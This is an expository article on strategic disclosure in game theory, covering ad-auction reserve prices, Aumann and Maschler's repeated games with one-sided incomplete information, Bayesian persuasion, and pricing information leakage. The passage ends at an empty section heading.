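# Strategic disclosure of sensitive information: when to keep a secret and when to use it

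## The problem: acting on a secret can reveal it

Strategic disclosure is the problem facing anyone who holds valuable private information and has to decide how much of it to use, how much to reveal, and when. The information has value while it stays private, and its holder can also gain by acting on it or announcing it, but either step can show other people what the holder knows, and they adjust. A trader who knows that a company is in trouble can profit by selling its shares, but the sale may warn the market. A government that reads another country's messages can frustrate its plans, but the other country may then change its codes. Most of the tools for analysing the problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. In game theory, a *secret* is a fact that one party, the *informed player*, knows and another party, the *opponent*,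 does not. The opponent watches what the informed player does and adapts.

### An advertiser and its bids

Online advertising is an everyday example. When someone opens a web page, the publisher often auctions the advertising space while the page loads. Each advertiser secretly knows roughly how much reaching that reader is worth to it. Suppose the highest bidder pays the runner-up's bid, or the publisher's minimum price (the "floor") if that is higher. In a single auction of this kind, an advertiser does best to bid exactly what the space is worth to it. A lower bid would not reduce the price it paid if it won, and could lose it a space worth more than that price.

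The auctions repeat, however, and the exchange that runs them keeps the bids. In May 2016 Google announced that its exchange would help publishers set floors automatically from historical data. Bellack (2016), in *Smarter optimizations to support a healthier programmatic market*, explained that Google had in many cases observed a gap of more than 50% between what buyers bid and what they paid, which publishers saw as lost revenue. Google had tried the new floors on about 15% of transactions and reported that publishers' revenue rose by more than 5%.

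The Justice Department's *With RPO, Advertisers Who Bid Higher Paid Pay Higher Prices Over Time*, prepared for its antitrust suit against Google, later illustrated the mechanism with round numbers. (RPO is "reserve price optimization", the practice of setting floors this way.) The publisher's own floor is $1. An advertiser whose past bids averaged $3 faces a floor of $2, while one whose bids averaged $2 faces a floor of $1.50. These figures are a litigant's illustration, not a record of actual sales. Suppose a space is worth $3 to an advertiser and rivals usually bid less than $1. If the advertiser bids $3, it wins at the $1 floor and comes out $2 ahead each time. Once the exchange raises the floor to $2 because of those bids, the advertiser comes out only $1 ahead. If it had bid $2 all along, it would still have won whenever rivals bid less than $1, and the floor would have risen only to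 $1.50, leaving a margin of $1.50. But it would have lost the occasional auction where a rival bid between $2 and $3.

The court's opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* includes a broader finding, that publishers "became adept at estimating advertisers' willingness to pay". And higher floors are only part of the danger. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Utility/Privacy Trade-off through the lens of Optimal Transport*, point out that the company running an auction may also bid in it on behalf of its own clients, as Google does, so that a competitor ends up holding the advertiser's figures. (Perchet worked at Criteo, a company that buys advertising space in such auctions, so this is the bidder's view of the matter.)

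This worry predates the internet. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that sealed auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid give every bidder a reason to bid truthfully. Yet sellers seldom used them. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) attribute this partly to fear of cheating, but especially to reasons for bidders to hide their true values that the simple model leaves out.

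### The trade-off

Using a secret brings a gain now, but it may bring a loss later if others learn the secret and change what they do. An informed player who will never meet the others again faces no later loss, so he should use everything he knows. If they meet every day, taking a small gain today can make him lose a large one over time.

The risk of revealing a secret also depends on how long the secret stays true. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) examines a game with two possible states. One player, Ian, knows the current state. The other, Una, doesn't, but she can see Ian's moves. Ian can always pick the move that pays best in the current round, but if he does so every time, Una can work out the state from his move and use it to limit his winnings. After each round, the state stays the same with a fixed probability and otherwise flips. If that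 probability is one half, knowing the current state doesn't help Una predict the next one, so Ian can use what he knows in every round without hurting his later winnings. If the state never flips, a single revealing move can tell Una the state for the rest of the game.

The harm from revealing a secret also depends on how freely the opponent can react. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) describe a buyer who wants one fresh fish every day. The fish is worth the same amount to him each day, and only he knows that amount. The seller sets a price each morning and would like to discover his limit and charge it. Suppose she believes that his limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If she could commit in advance to a price of 1/2 every day, she would sell half the time on average and expect to earn n/4 over n days. If she cannot commit,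 buying at a good price invites a higher price the next day, so the buyer has reason to refuse prices he would otherwise pay. Earlier work that Devanur and colleagues build on shows that the seller then charges the lowest possible price on all but the last few days, and her total earnings never exceed a fixed amount, however many days there are.

The seller does much better if she promises never to raise the price after a sale. Her earnings then grow with the square root of the number of days, because the buyer can buy without risking a higher price later. He still has some reason to hold out, since refusing may lower the price. The buyer's secret is the same in all these versions, but he hides it more when the seller could use it to do him more harm.

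### How a secret gets out

*Using* a secret means acting on it, and *disclosing* it means stating it openly. The two are easy to confuse because either can reveal the secret to an opponent, but they benefit the holder in different ways. The advertiser who bids $3 wants the advertising space and would prefer that nobody drew any conclusion from the bid. Someone who discloses a secret wants others to know it, and gains only through what they then believe or do. The same party can do both within seconds. According to Bellack, Google used past bids to calculate a floor and then stated the floor to buyers in the request for bids.

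A single action can give a secret away. A traveller who buys an expensive air ticket without hesitating shows the airline something about what she will pay. Boursier and Perchet note that she may do better in the long run by refusing some offers that look good, and they compare her to a poker player who bluffs.

In other cases no single action reveals much, but a run of successes does. A card player who has learned to read a rival's body language can win one surprising hand and pass it off as luck, but after ten such hands the rival leaves the table. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models this with an opponent who keeps a running estimate of how often the informed player will guess her move, and who stops dealing with him once the estimate passes a limit. If her estimate starts at 1/4, as though she had already seen one correct guess in four, three correct guesses in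 a row raise it to 2/5, 3/6 and then 4/7. With a limit of 1/2, she stops dealing with him after the third success, unless he deliberately misses in between. She counts successes without considering whether the misses look staged, and Wang concedes that a more thoughtful opponent would probably notice the pattern.

When the holder of a secret announces it, the opponent only has to decide whether to believe it. Announcing a secret is therefore the quickest way to reveal it, and is usually irreversible, but the holder at least chooses the timing and wording. A holder who acts on a secret without announcing it leaves the opponent to draw her own conclusions, and may not find out what they were.

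### Pure conflict and mixed strategies

The basic theory simplifies the problem to a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. In an example with no secret, one player chooses Top or Bottom while the other chooses Left or Right at the same moment. The second player pays the first $1 if the choices are Top and Left, or Bottom and Right. Otherwise no money changes hands.

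If the first player always chooses Top, the second will soon choose Right every time and pay nothing. So the first player should toss a coin. He then wins half the time whatever the other does, an average of 50 cents a round. A rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. The second player can also toss a coin, which ensures that she pays no more than 50 cents on average. Since he can guarantee that much and she can prevent any more, 50 cents is the *value* of the game. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the value as the fair price for the first player to pay the second for the right to play.

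Few real dealings are pure conflict. The fish seller and her customer, for example, both gain from a sale. But assuming pure conflict is useful because the opponent will then use anything she learns against the informed player, which makes the harm from being found out easiest to see.

Such a game contains a secret when chance picks one of two versions of it, A or B, and only the informed player learns which. The two players then play that version repeatedly, each seeing what the other does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced games of this kind in the 1960s, and *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces them to an effort to model disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

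### What the opponent can infer

Before play begins, the opponent thinks A and B are equally likely, so her *prior* probability for A is 1/2. Renault gives an example in which the informed player plays Top with probability 3/4 if the secret is A and 1/4 if it is B. The opponent knows this rule and sees him play Top. What probability should she now give to A?

It helps to imagine 800 such games. In about 400 of them the secret is A, and the informed player plays Top in 300 of those. In the other 400 the secret is B, and he plays Top in 100. So she would see Top in 400 games altogether, and in 300 of them the secret is A. Her new probability for A, the *posterior*, is 300/400, or 3/4. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It divides the chance of seeing Top with secret A by the chance of seeing Top at all:

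P(A given Top) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = (3/8) / (4/8) = 3/4.

Had she seen Bottom, the same steps would have taken her down to 1/4. The change from prior to posterior is the *leakage* that the action causes. How much leaks depends on how strongly the informed player lets the secret steer his choice:

| Strategy | Chance of Top if A | Chance of Top if B | Posterior for A after Top | Posterior for A after Bottom |
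|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-revealing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partially revealing | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Fully revealing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under a *non-revealing* strategy, the informed player's chance of choosing each action doesn't depend on the secret. The opponent learns nothing, but the informed player has to play as if he didn't know the secret either. Under a *fully revealing* strategy, the opponent can work out the secret from his actions, and a *partially revealing* one leaves her better informed but still unsure. In the game from which Renault takes the 3/4 and 1/4, the non-revealing and fully revealing strategies both earn the informed player nothing in the long run, while the partially revealing one earns him an average of 1 a round.

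In that strategy, the informed player makes his random choice once, at the start, and then repeats the same action for ever. If he drew afresh every round with the same probabilities, the opponent could average out the randomness and gradually learn the secret. After two Tops in a row, the opponent's probability for A would be 9/10, and after three it would be 27/28.

The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the buyer's rule, but in practice she has to guess it. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study repeated sales when some buyers plan ahead and others buy whenever the price is below what the good is worth to them. If every buyer were of the second kind, the seller could conclude from a refusal that the good was worth less to the buyer than the price. She cannot be sure of this when some buyers plan ahead, because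 they may refuse a price even when the good is worth more to them.

With only two rounds of trade, Patel and colleagues find that adding a few simple buyers to a population of planners can leave the seller even worse off. The simple buyers make a refusal more believable, so planners can refuse and pass for simple buyers. Over an endless series of sales, however, adding simple buyers rules out the outcome in which the seller learns nothing and gives the good away, and there are other outcomes in which she learns a lot and earns a fair share of what binding promises would have brought her. So the prediction that a patient buyer will keep his secret depends on who else the seller thinks she might be facing.

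Laboratory experiments can reproduce these games exactly, including the players' prior beliefs, so they can test whether people hide what they know as well as the theory says they should, though the stakes are usually small. Field data on insiders, companies and software flaws involve real money and real rivals, but researchers often have to infer what the holder of the secret knew. Case histories of codebreaking and intelligence sometimes record the holders' own reasons, but they don't show what would have happened if the holders had chosen differently.

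## Theory: repeated games against an opponent who learns

The mathematics of using a secret against an opponent who is watching began as Cold War contract work. In the mid-1960s Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, was advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on its talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. In *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2005), Aumann recalled that he and his colleague Michael Maschler were struck that the same parties met repeatedly and neither knew how many weapons the other held. An American offer at one meeting might change what the Soviets believed about the American arsenal, and so change what they did at the next.

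Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns developed a theory of such dealings in reports for the agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were hard to get for decades. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalled that he came across their codes (ACDA ST/80, ST/116 and ST/143) in 1978 but couldn't find the reports until a colleague gave him copies. MIT Press published the work as a book in 1995. Aumann summarized the theory as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it", though he warned that any short summary would mislead. The theory also determines how much the informed player should reveal, which varies greatly from game to game.

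### The model

The model is the game described in the previous section, in which only the informed player knows whether the secret is A or B. Each secret has its own payoff table, which stays the same for all n rounds, and the players move simultaneously in each round. The opponent sees his moves but doesn't learn how many points she has lost until the game ends. Both players know p, her prior probability that the secret is A. The informed player tries to maximize his average score per round, and she tries to minimize it.

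*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) adapts three such games from the early literature for a laboratory experiment, which a later section describes. The games make good worked examples because they look alike but call for opposite conduct. Here they are called Reveal, Hide and Split, after the best way to play each over many rounds. In all three, A and B are equally likely. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and his opponent chooses a column. The table shows the informed player's points. His opponent gets the rest of a fixed total (10 in Reveal and Hide, 9 in Split), so she loses every point he gains.

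| Game | His move | A: Left | A: Centre | A: Right | B: Left | B: Centre | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Top | 6 | – | 4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Reveal | Bottom | 0 | – | 0 | 4 | – | 6 |
| Hide | Top | 10 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Hide | Bottom | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Split | Top | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Split | Bottom | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

In every game, the matching move (Top if the secret is A, Bottom if it is B) is never worse than the other move for the player who knows the secret. In a single round he should play it, which earns him 5 points on average in Reveal and in Hide, and 6 in Split.

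Over several rounds, the matching move reveals his secret. Suppose he always plays it in Hide. He averages 5 points in the first round, but if she sees Top, she knows the secret is A and plays Right from then on. He never scores again, so he averages 1 point per round over five rounds. If he had tossed a coin between Top and Bottom in every round, regardless of the secret, he would have averaged 2.5.

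### The value of ignoring the secret

If the informed player never lets the secret affect his moves, the game is the same as one in which nobody knows the table. Both players can then treat it as a single table, the average of A and B with weights p and 1 − p, and the value of that game is u(p). In Hide, with p at 1/2, the averaged table has 5 for Top and Left, 5 for Bottom and Right, and 0 elsewhere. The value of Hide's averaged game is u(p) = 10p(1 − p), which is 2.5 at p = 1/2.

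The same calculation at p = 1/2 gives 2.5 for Reveal and 3 for Split. When p is 0 or 1, the opponent already knows the table, and u is 0 in Hide, 4 in Reveal and 3 in Split. So u(p) is how well he does by acting as if he did not know the table when her belief is p. The rest of the theory uses little besides u.

### A fixed number of rounds

Write v<sub>n</sub>(p) for the value of the game with n rounds. The theory finds it one round at a time with a recursive formula:

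v<sub>n+1</sub>(p) = 1/(n + 1) × max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> [ g(p, x, y) + n × Σ<sub>i</sub> P(i) v<sub>n</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) ]

Here x is the informed player's rule for the first round, which gives the probability of each move for each secret, and y is the opponent's mixture of columns. The term g is his expected score in that round, P(i) is the chance that he makes move i, and p<sub>i</sub> is her posterior after seeing it. He picks the rule that maximises his expected score this round plus the value of the remaining n rounds, given what she will then believe.

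Two rounds of Hide show the formula at work. Suppose that in the first round he plays the matching move with probability x, where x is at least 1/2. This earns him 5x on average, whichever column she picks. Having seen his move, she gives probability x to the table that it suggests. In the last round he has nothing left to protect, so he plays the matching move for certain. She guards against the likelier table, and he scores only when the other one is true, which earns him 10(1 − x). His total is

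5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x.

If he raises x by a tenth, he gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. He should therefore set x at 1/2, reveal nothing, and use the secret only at the end, which gives him an average of 3.75 points.

With three rounds, his best plan is still to hide until the last one. With four, Jacquemet and Koessler calculate that he should play the matching move with probability 4/7 in the first round, which raises her belief in the table his move suggests from 1/2 to 4/7. This small leak earns him about a third of a point immediately and doesn't reduce his later payoff, because three rounds of Hide are worth 10 points in total to him at either belief. His average rises to 3.21, from the 3.125 he would get by hiding until the last round.

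These are the values at a prior of 1/2, as Jacquemet and Koessler calculated them:

| Game | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit | Secret ignored, u(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hide | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Split | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |

In any game of this kind, the value to the informed player never rises as the number of rounds grows, because the opponent has more time to use what she learns. It never falls below u(p), because the informed player can always ignore what he knows.

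### The long run

Aumann and Maschler's main theorem shows that v<sub>n</sub>(p) approaches cav u(p) as n grows, so the limit can be found without the recursion. The function cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph is the shape a string would take if stretched tightly over the graph of u from p = 0 to p = 1.

In Hide, the graph of u is a single hill, so the string lies on it everywhere. Cav u therefore equals u, and the secret adds nothing to his long-run payoff. In Reveal, the graph is 4 at both ends and dips to about 2.5 in the middle. The string runs straight across at 4, so his best play is to move her belief to one of the ends, where she knows the secret. In Split, the graph has two peaks of 4.5, at 1/4 and 3/4, with a valley of 3 between them. The string runs from peak to peak, so he should move her belief to 1/4 or 3/4 and leave it there.

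The formulas for u also show how much a player loses by using the wrong policy. The figures are long-run averages from a prior of 1/2. The middle column is for a player who randomizes once, choosing the matching move with probability 3/4, and then reveals nothing more.

| Game | Ignore the secret | One 3/4–1/4 choice | Reveal everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Hide | 2.5 | 1.875 | 0 |
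| Split | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

Reveal and Hide differ in how much harm an informed opponent can do. In Reveal, she can cut his score for the matching move from 6 to 4 but no lower, while acting ignorant would make him play a worthless move half the time. In Hide, she can cut it to 0. In Split, she can hold him to 3 by playing Right if he ignores the secret, or Centre if she is sure that the secret is A. But when he has played Top and her belief in A is 3/4, Centre and Right each give him 4.5 on average and Left gives him 7.5, so she can't hold him to 3. Split is a rescaled copy of the game that supplied the 3/4 and 1/4 in the previous section, with every payoff multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 3.

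### Why he can guarantee it

The informed player controls the odds of each move, and this lets him choose where the opponent's belief will land. Suppose he wants it to end at one of several points p<sub>s</sub>, reaching each with probability λ<sub>s</sub>. The only restriction is that these points must average out to the prior. He can't make her more confident of A on average, because she knows his rule and allows for it. Subject to that, the "splitting lemma" gives the rule that works. When the secret is k, he sends signal s with probability

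λ<sub>s</sub> × p<sub>s</sub>(k) / p(k),

where p(k) and p<sub>s</sub>(k) are her probabilities for k before and after the signal.

If the prior on A in Split is 0.4 instead of 1/2, the peaks are still at 1/4 and 3/4. They average to 0.4 if her belief moves to 3/4 with probability 0.3 and to 1/4 with probability 0.7. Under the rule, he chooses Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.5625 if the secret is A, and with probability 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 if it is B. Her belief in A is then 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom. He repeats the same move forever and averages 4.5, whereas ignoring the secret would have earned him 3.6.

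In general, once her belief has reached p<sub>s</sub>, he plays as though he had forgotten the secret and earns u(p<sub>s</sub>). His average payoff is the weighted sum of these values, and the largest such sum is cav u(p). In some games he has to signal through a few coded opening moves that earn him little, but these don't affect his long-run average.

The informed player never needs more signals than there are possible secrets. A similar limit holds in continuous-time games, such as one where a pursuer tries to work out which secret target an evader is heading for. According to *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), earlier studies found that the informed player in these games never needs to randomise among more moves than there are secrets. This makes it practical to compute strategies for games as large as a model of football.

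### Why she can hold him to it

The proof that he can't do better uses a limit on how much her belief can change. Her belief always lies between 0 and 1, and its expected change in each round is zero, so the expected squared changes, added up over the whole game, can't exceed p(1 − p). For a prior of 1/2, that limit is 1/4, however long the game lasts. A long game must therefore have many rounds in which her belief hardly changes.

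Renault shows that in each round the expected change in her belief is exactly equal to a measure of how far the informed player's move depends on the secret. In this model, to use the secret is to leak it, in the same amount. If her belief hardly moves in a round, he is hardly using what he knows, and an opponent who plays well for her current belief holds him to about u of that belief. Her beliefs average out to the prior, so his long-run score can't be above cav u(p) by more than a shrinking margin:

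v<sub>T</sub>(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × Σ<sub>k</sub> √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T

T is the number of rounds and M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs. With two equally likely secrets, the margin is M/√T.

This argument assumes that she knows his rule. Aumann and Maschler removed that assumption using a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. The opponent tracks her average loss so far if the table is A and if it is B, and she can calculate both because she has seen every move. In Hide, with a prior of 1/2, she aims to keep both averages at or below 2.5. If he plays Top too often, the average for A rises and she plays Right more. She doesn't need to guess his intentions, and her excess loss still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

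For the three games here, the bound M/√T is much larger than the actual gap between the value and its limit. In Reveal the gap is exactly 1/n, and Split reaches its limit in the second round. After five rounds Hide is 0.57 above its limit, while the general bound is about 4.5. But no bound that shrinks faster than 1/√T can hold for every game. Renault gives an example, due to Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which the secret is worthless in the long run but the informed player's average gain over T rounds, from a prior of 1/2, is close to 0.4/√T. His average gain goes to zero, but his total gain keeps growing, to about 4 points after 100 rounds and 40 after 10,000.

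### What the opponent can see

The model assumes that the opponent sees every move and no payoffs. Both halves of that assumption matter a great deal, as Hide shows.

In Hide, he scores 10 only with Top against Left when the secret is A, or with Bottom against Right when it is B. If she could see her losses after each round, she would learn the secret the first time she lost 10 points, and he would never score again. His long-run average would fall from 2.5 to 0. If she could see neither his moves nor her losses, he could play the matching move in every round and average 5.

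The theorem covers both cases if u is defined more broadly, as the most he can earn with strategies that leave her belief unchanged, given whatever signals reach her. These strategies may depend on the secret. Sorin points out that when she doesn't see everything, he can use information without revealing it, and what counts is whether he reveals it. If every possible strategy reveals something, as in Hide with visible losses, u is minus infinity for uncertain beliefs, and the string runs straight between the two ends of the graph. With imperfect signals, the value can also take longer to reach its limit. If the signals don't depend on the secret, Renault finds that the gap between the value and its limit is of order 1/T<sup>1/3</sup>.

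This version is more practical than the basic model for someone with a secret to use. A trader in an asset whose final value nobody will learn for years is close to the basic model, but a trader whose profits appear in tomorrow's prices is closer to Hide with visible losses.

### When each side has a secret

The theory gives a weaker result when both sides have secrets, as they did in the Geneva talks, because the infinitely repeated game may then have no value. Mertens and Zamir built a game in which the first player can guarantee no more than −1/4, while the second can't hold him below 0. The gap arises because each side does better by waiting for the other to finish revealing information. Games with a fixed number of rounds still have values, and these still converge as the number of rounds grows.

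A game with a single secret can also lack a long-run value if the informed player doesn't know his opponent's prior. He needs her prior to apply the splitting rule, because the same move leads to different posteriors from different priors. Sorin and Zamir found such a game, which they described as having a lack of information on "one and a half" sides.

### Secrets that change, and aims other than the average

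In Aumann and Maschler's model, the secret never changes. Renault's 2018 survey gives values for the version described in the previous section, in which it can change between rounds. If the table in Hide stays the same from one round to the next with probability 1/2, the long-run value is 5. At 2/3 the value is 4, and with a permanent secret it is 2.5. Between these cases the problem is surprisingly hard, and the value for a probability of 0.9 was still an open question at the time of the survey.

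Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, studied an informed player whose secret changes over time and who gives later rounds less weight than earlier ones. If the opponent's initial belief matches the long-run frequencies of the secret's possible states, putting more weight on later rounds never raises the informed player's value. This need not hold for some other initial beliefs. If every state keeps recurring without a fixed cycle, the value also approaches its limit, as he becomes more patient, faster than the known bound for a permanent secret.

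Some people care about something other than their average score. An investor may dislike swings in profit, and a research team may only need its rate of breakthroughs to pass some threshold. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, allowed any goal that no finite stretch of play can affect. They proved that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, and that he can guarantee it by making one disclosure at the start and never using the secret again. Spreading the disclosure out doesn't help him, because his opponent can wait until it is complete and then respond.

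The opponent's side of the theorem does not carry over as well. Without a score for each round, she has no running totals to guide her, so she has to track her belief, which requires knowing his rule. Castellon Koltun and colleagues give an example in which no single strategy of hers limits him to what he can guarantee, and the game has no value. Their result does not cover goals that give extra weight to early rounds.

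### When interests partly coincide

In a game of pure conflict, the informed player reveals only what he has to. If both players can gain from the same outcome, he may want the other player to know the truth, but he has to get her to believe him. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns described a kind of agreement for this case, which Renault calls a joint plan. The informed player first sends a random message, with odds that depend on the secret, so that her belief splits as before. The message determines a pattern of moves that both then follow. If either departs from the pattern, the other punishes for the rest of the game.

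A plan like this holds together under three conditions:

- After each message, the opponent must expect at least as much as she could secure if he were trying to hurt her.
- The informed player must do at least as well as he could by fighting.
- For each secret, every message that he might send must pay him equally, and no other message may pay him more, so that he has no reason to lie.

Robert Simon and colleagues proved in 1995 that such a plan always exists when one player has the secret and both see all the moves.

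When the two players prefer different plans, they can use their own moves to choose between them fairly. Each picks one of two actions by coin toss, and they follow one plan if the actions match and the other if they don't. Neither player can shift the odds alone. The players can alternate messages with these lotteries to reach agreements that they couldn't reach with a single message.

Sorin notes that in some of these games no equilibrium includes cooperation, even though it would be better for both players, because they can't trust each other. Jonathan Shalev proved in 1994 that if the secret affects only the informed player's own payoffs and the players are very patient, any equilibrium result can also be reached through an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals everything, so that player loses nothing by being open. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows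 that when players are patient but still discount the future, equilibria with a finite number of revelations come as close as one likes to every equilibrium payoff.

### Bayesian persuasion

Splitting beliefs has been most influential in Bayesian persuasion, a theory without repetition that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender chooses a rule for what evidence to produce, and a receiver sees the evidence, updates her belief and acts. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, argues that Aumann and Maschler's games supply the basic tools for studying this and other kinds of strategic communication. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits Aumann and Maschler with belief splitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the version in which the sender commits to a rule.

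Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. With no evidence, she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor's investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30%. He can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Then 60% of defendants look guilty and half of those are, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the investigation works.

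This splits the judge's belief of 0.3 into either 0 or 1/2. The prosecutor's payoff, as a function of the judge's belief, is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from there up. A string stretched over that graph has a height of 0.6 at a belief of 0.3. In general, the sender's best payoff is the height of the string at the prior, and disclosure helps him only if the string lies above the graph there. The graph differs in meaning from u because it shows what the sender earns when the receiver does what is best for her, whereas in a repeated game of pure conflict, what is best for her is always what is worst for him.

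The two theories also differ over commitment. Persuasion models give the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do (Kamenica 2019). The prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows what it will find. Otherwise he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would stop listening. Aumann and Maschler's informed player needs no such power, because he is guaranteed cav u even if his opponent knows his rule.

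Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, found that a sender's reputation in a repeated game can only partly replace commitment. They studied a long-lived sender and a series of short-lived receivers who, after each round, get a noisy signal of what the sender knew. He can match the payoff from full commitment only when the best rule he could commit to is of a type they call honest. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) considers buyers who rely on a product test until bad purchases teach them not to. It identifies conditions in which the disclosure rule that is best for a single encounter does worse over time than telling buyers everything.

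### An opponent who reasons badly

In pure conflict, both guarantees hold whatever the other player does. If the opponent reasons poorly, the informed player still gets at least cav u in the long run, and may get more. The theory doesn't specify how much more, because that depends on the opponent's mistakes. Recent work on persuasion has begun to address this question for receivers who misread evidence in a consistent way.

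*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that if the receiver's belief is always a fixed distortion of the correct one, the sender can still plan a single disclosure by stretching a string over a graph of his payoffs, redrawn to show what he earns from her distorted beliefs.

But a single disclosure may not be enough when no one piece of evidence fully convinces the receiver. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a strategy for this case. The sender first reveals the truth. If it is bad for him, he stops, and the receiver has only partly absorbed it. If it is good for him, he keeps repeating the same conclusive evidence, and each repetition moves her beliefs further. With enough repetitions, he does better than by saying nothing, even in cases where no single disclosure would have helped him. The repeats would have no effect on a receiver who updated correctly, because she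 would have learned everything from the first message.

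## Theory: putting a price on leaked information

Aumann and Maschler showed exactly how much the informed player should reveal, but he can follow their advice only if he knows the whole game, including what the opponent can do, what she sees and how her moves affect his payoff. An advertiser rarely knows how an exchange will use his past bids to set future price floors. If he changes his bidding to protect himself, the exchange can change its method, and he may have to adjust again. Boursier and Perchet consider the best long-term strategy impossible to compute when both sides keep adapting like this. They propose that the informed player instead set a price on each unit of information his actions reveal, and look for the strategy with the lowest total cost, including the price of the leaked information.

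### Leakage as a cost

Suppose that the secret is one of K possibilities, and that the opponent's prior for secret k is p(k). Action x causes the informed player a loss c(x, k) if the secret is k. He chooses the probabilities of his actions for each secret, so as to minimise

E[ c(x, k) + λ × KL(p<sub>x</sub>, p) ]

The average E runs over secrets and actions, and p<sub>x</sub> is the opponent's posterior after she sees x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

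KL(p<sub>x</sub>, p) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>x</sub>(k) × ln( p<sub>x</sub>(k) / p(k) )

The leak is 0 if the action tells the observer nothing. With two equally likely secrets, an action that raises her belief in one of them from 1/2 to 3/4 leaks 0.13 units, and one that makes her certain leaks ln 2, or 0.69. Going from 3/4 to certainty therefore adds more than four times as much leakage as going from 1/2 to 3/4.

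The leakage price λ is the payoff he would give up to avoid one unit of leakage. If λ is 0, he plays the best action for each secret and usually gives the secret away. If λ is infinite, he plays the best non-revealing strategy. Between these extremes he randomises, shifting probability towards the action that suits the secret. As in the previous section, the opponent knows his strategy and updates her belief correctly.

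### Two secrets and two actions

Take two equally likely secrets, A and B, and two actions. One action fits A and the other fits B. The informed player loses 1 if his action doesn't fit the secret, and nothing if it does. Suppose he plays the fitting action with probability x. His expected loss is 1 − x, and the opponent's posterior for the secret that his action fits is x. The total cost is

(1 − x) + λ × [ ln 2 + x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) ].

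If he raises x slightly, each unit of increase saves him one unit of loss and adds λ × ln(x/(1 − x)) in leakage charges. These balance when ln(x/(1 − x)) = 1/λ, so the best x is

x = 1/(1 + e<sup>−1/λ</sup>).

At λ = 1, he should play the fitting action with probability 0.73. His total loss is then 0.38, compared with 0.50 if he hides the secret completely and 0.69 if he reveals it.

| Price λ | Chance of fitting action | Expected loss | Leakage | Total cost | Cost of hiding | Cost of revealing |
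|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

In this example he always leaks a little, however high the price, because the first small move away from 1/2 costs almost nothing. He never reveals everything at a positive price, because the last step to certainty costs too much.

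His behavior changes if he has a third action, a compromise that loses 0.3 whichever secret is true. Below a price of about 0.56, he ignores the compromise and plays the action that fits the secret at least 86% of the time. Above that price, he always plays the compromise. His leakage drops from 0.29 to zero at that price, so a tiny error in the price can switch him from a fairly revealing strategy to one that reveals nothing.

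### Finding the best strategy

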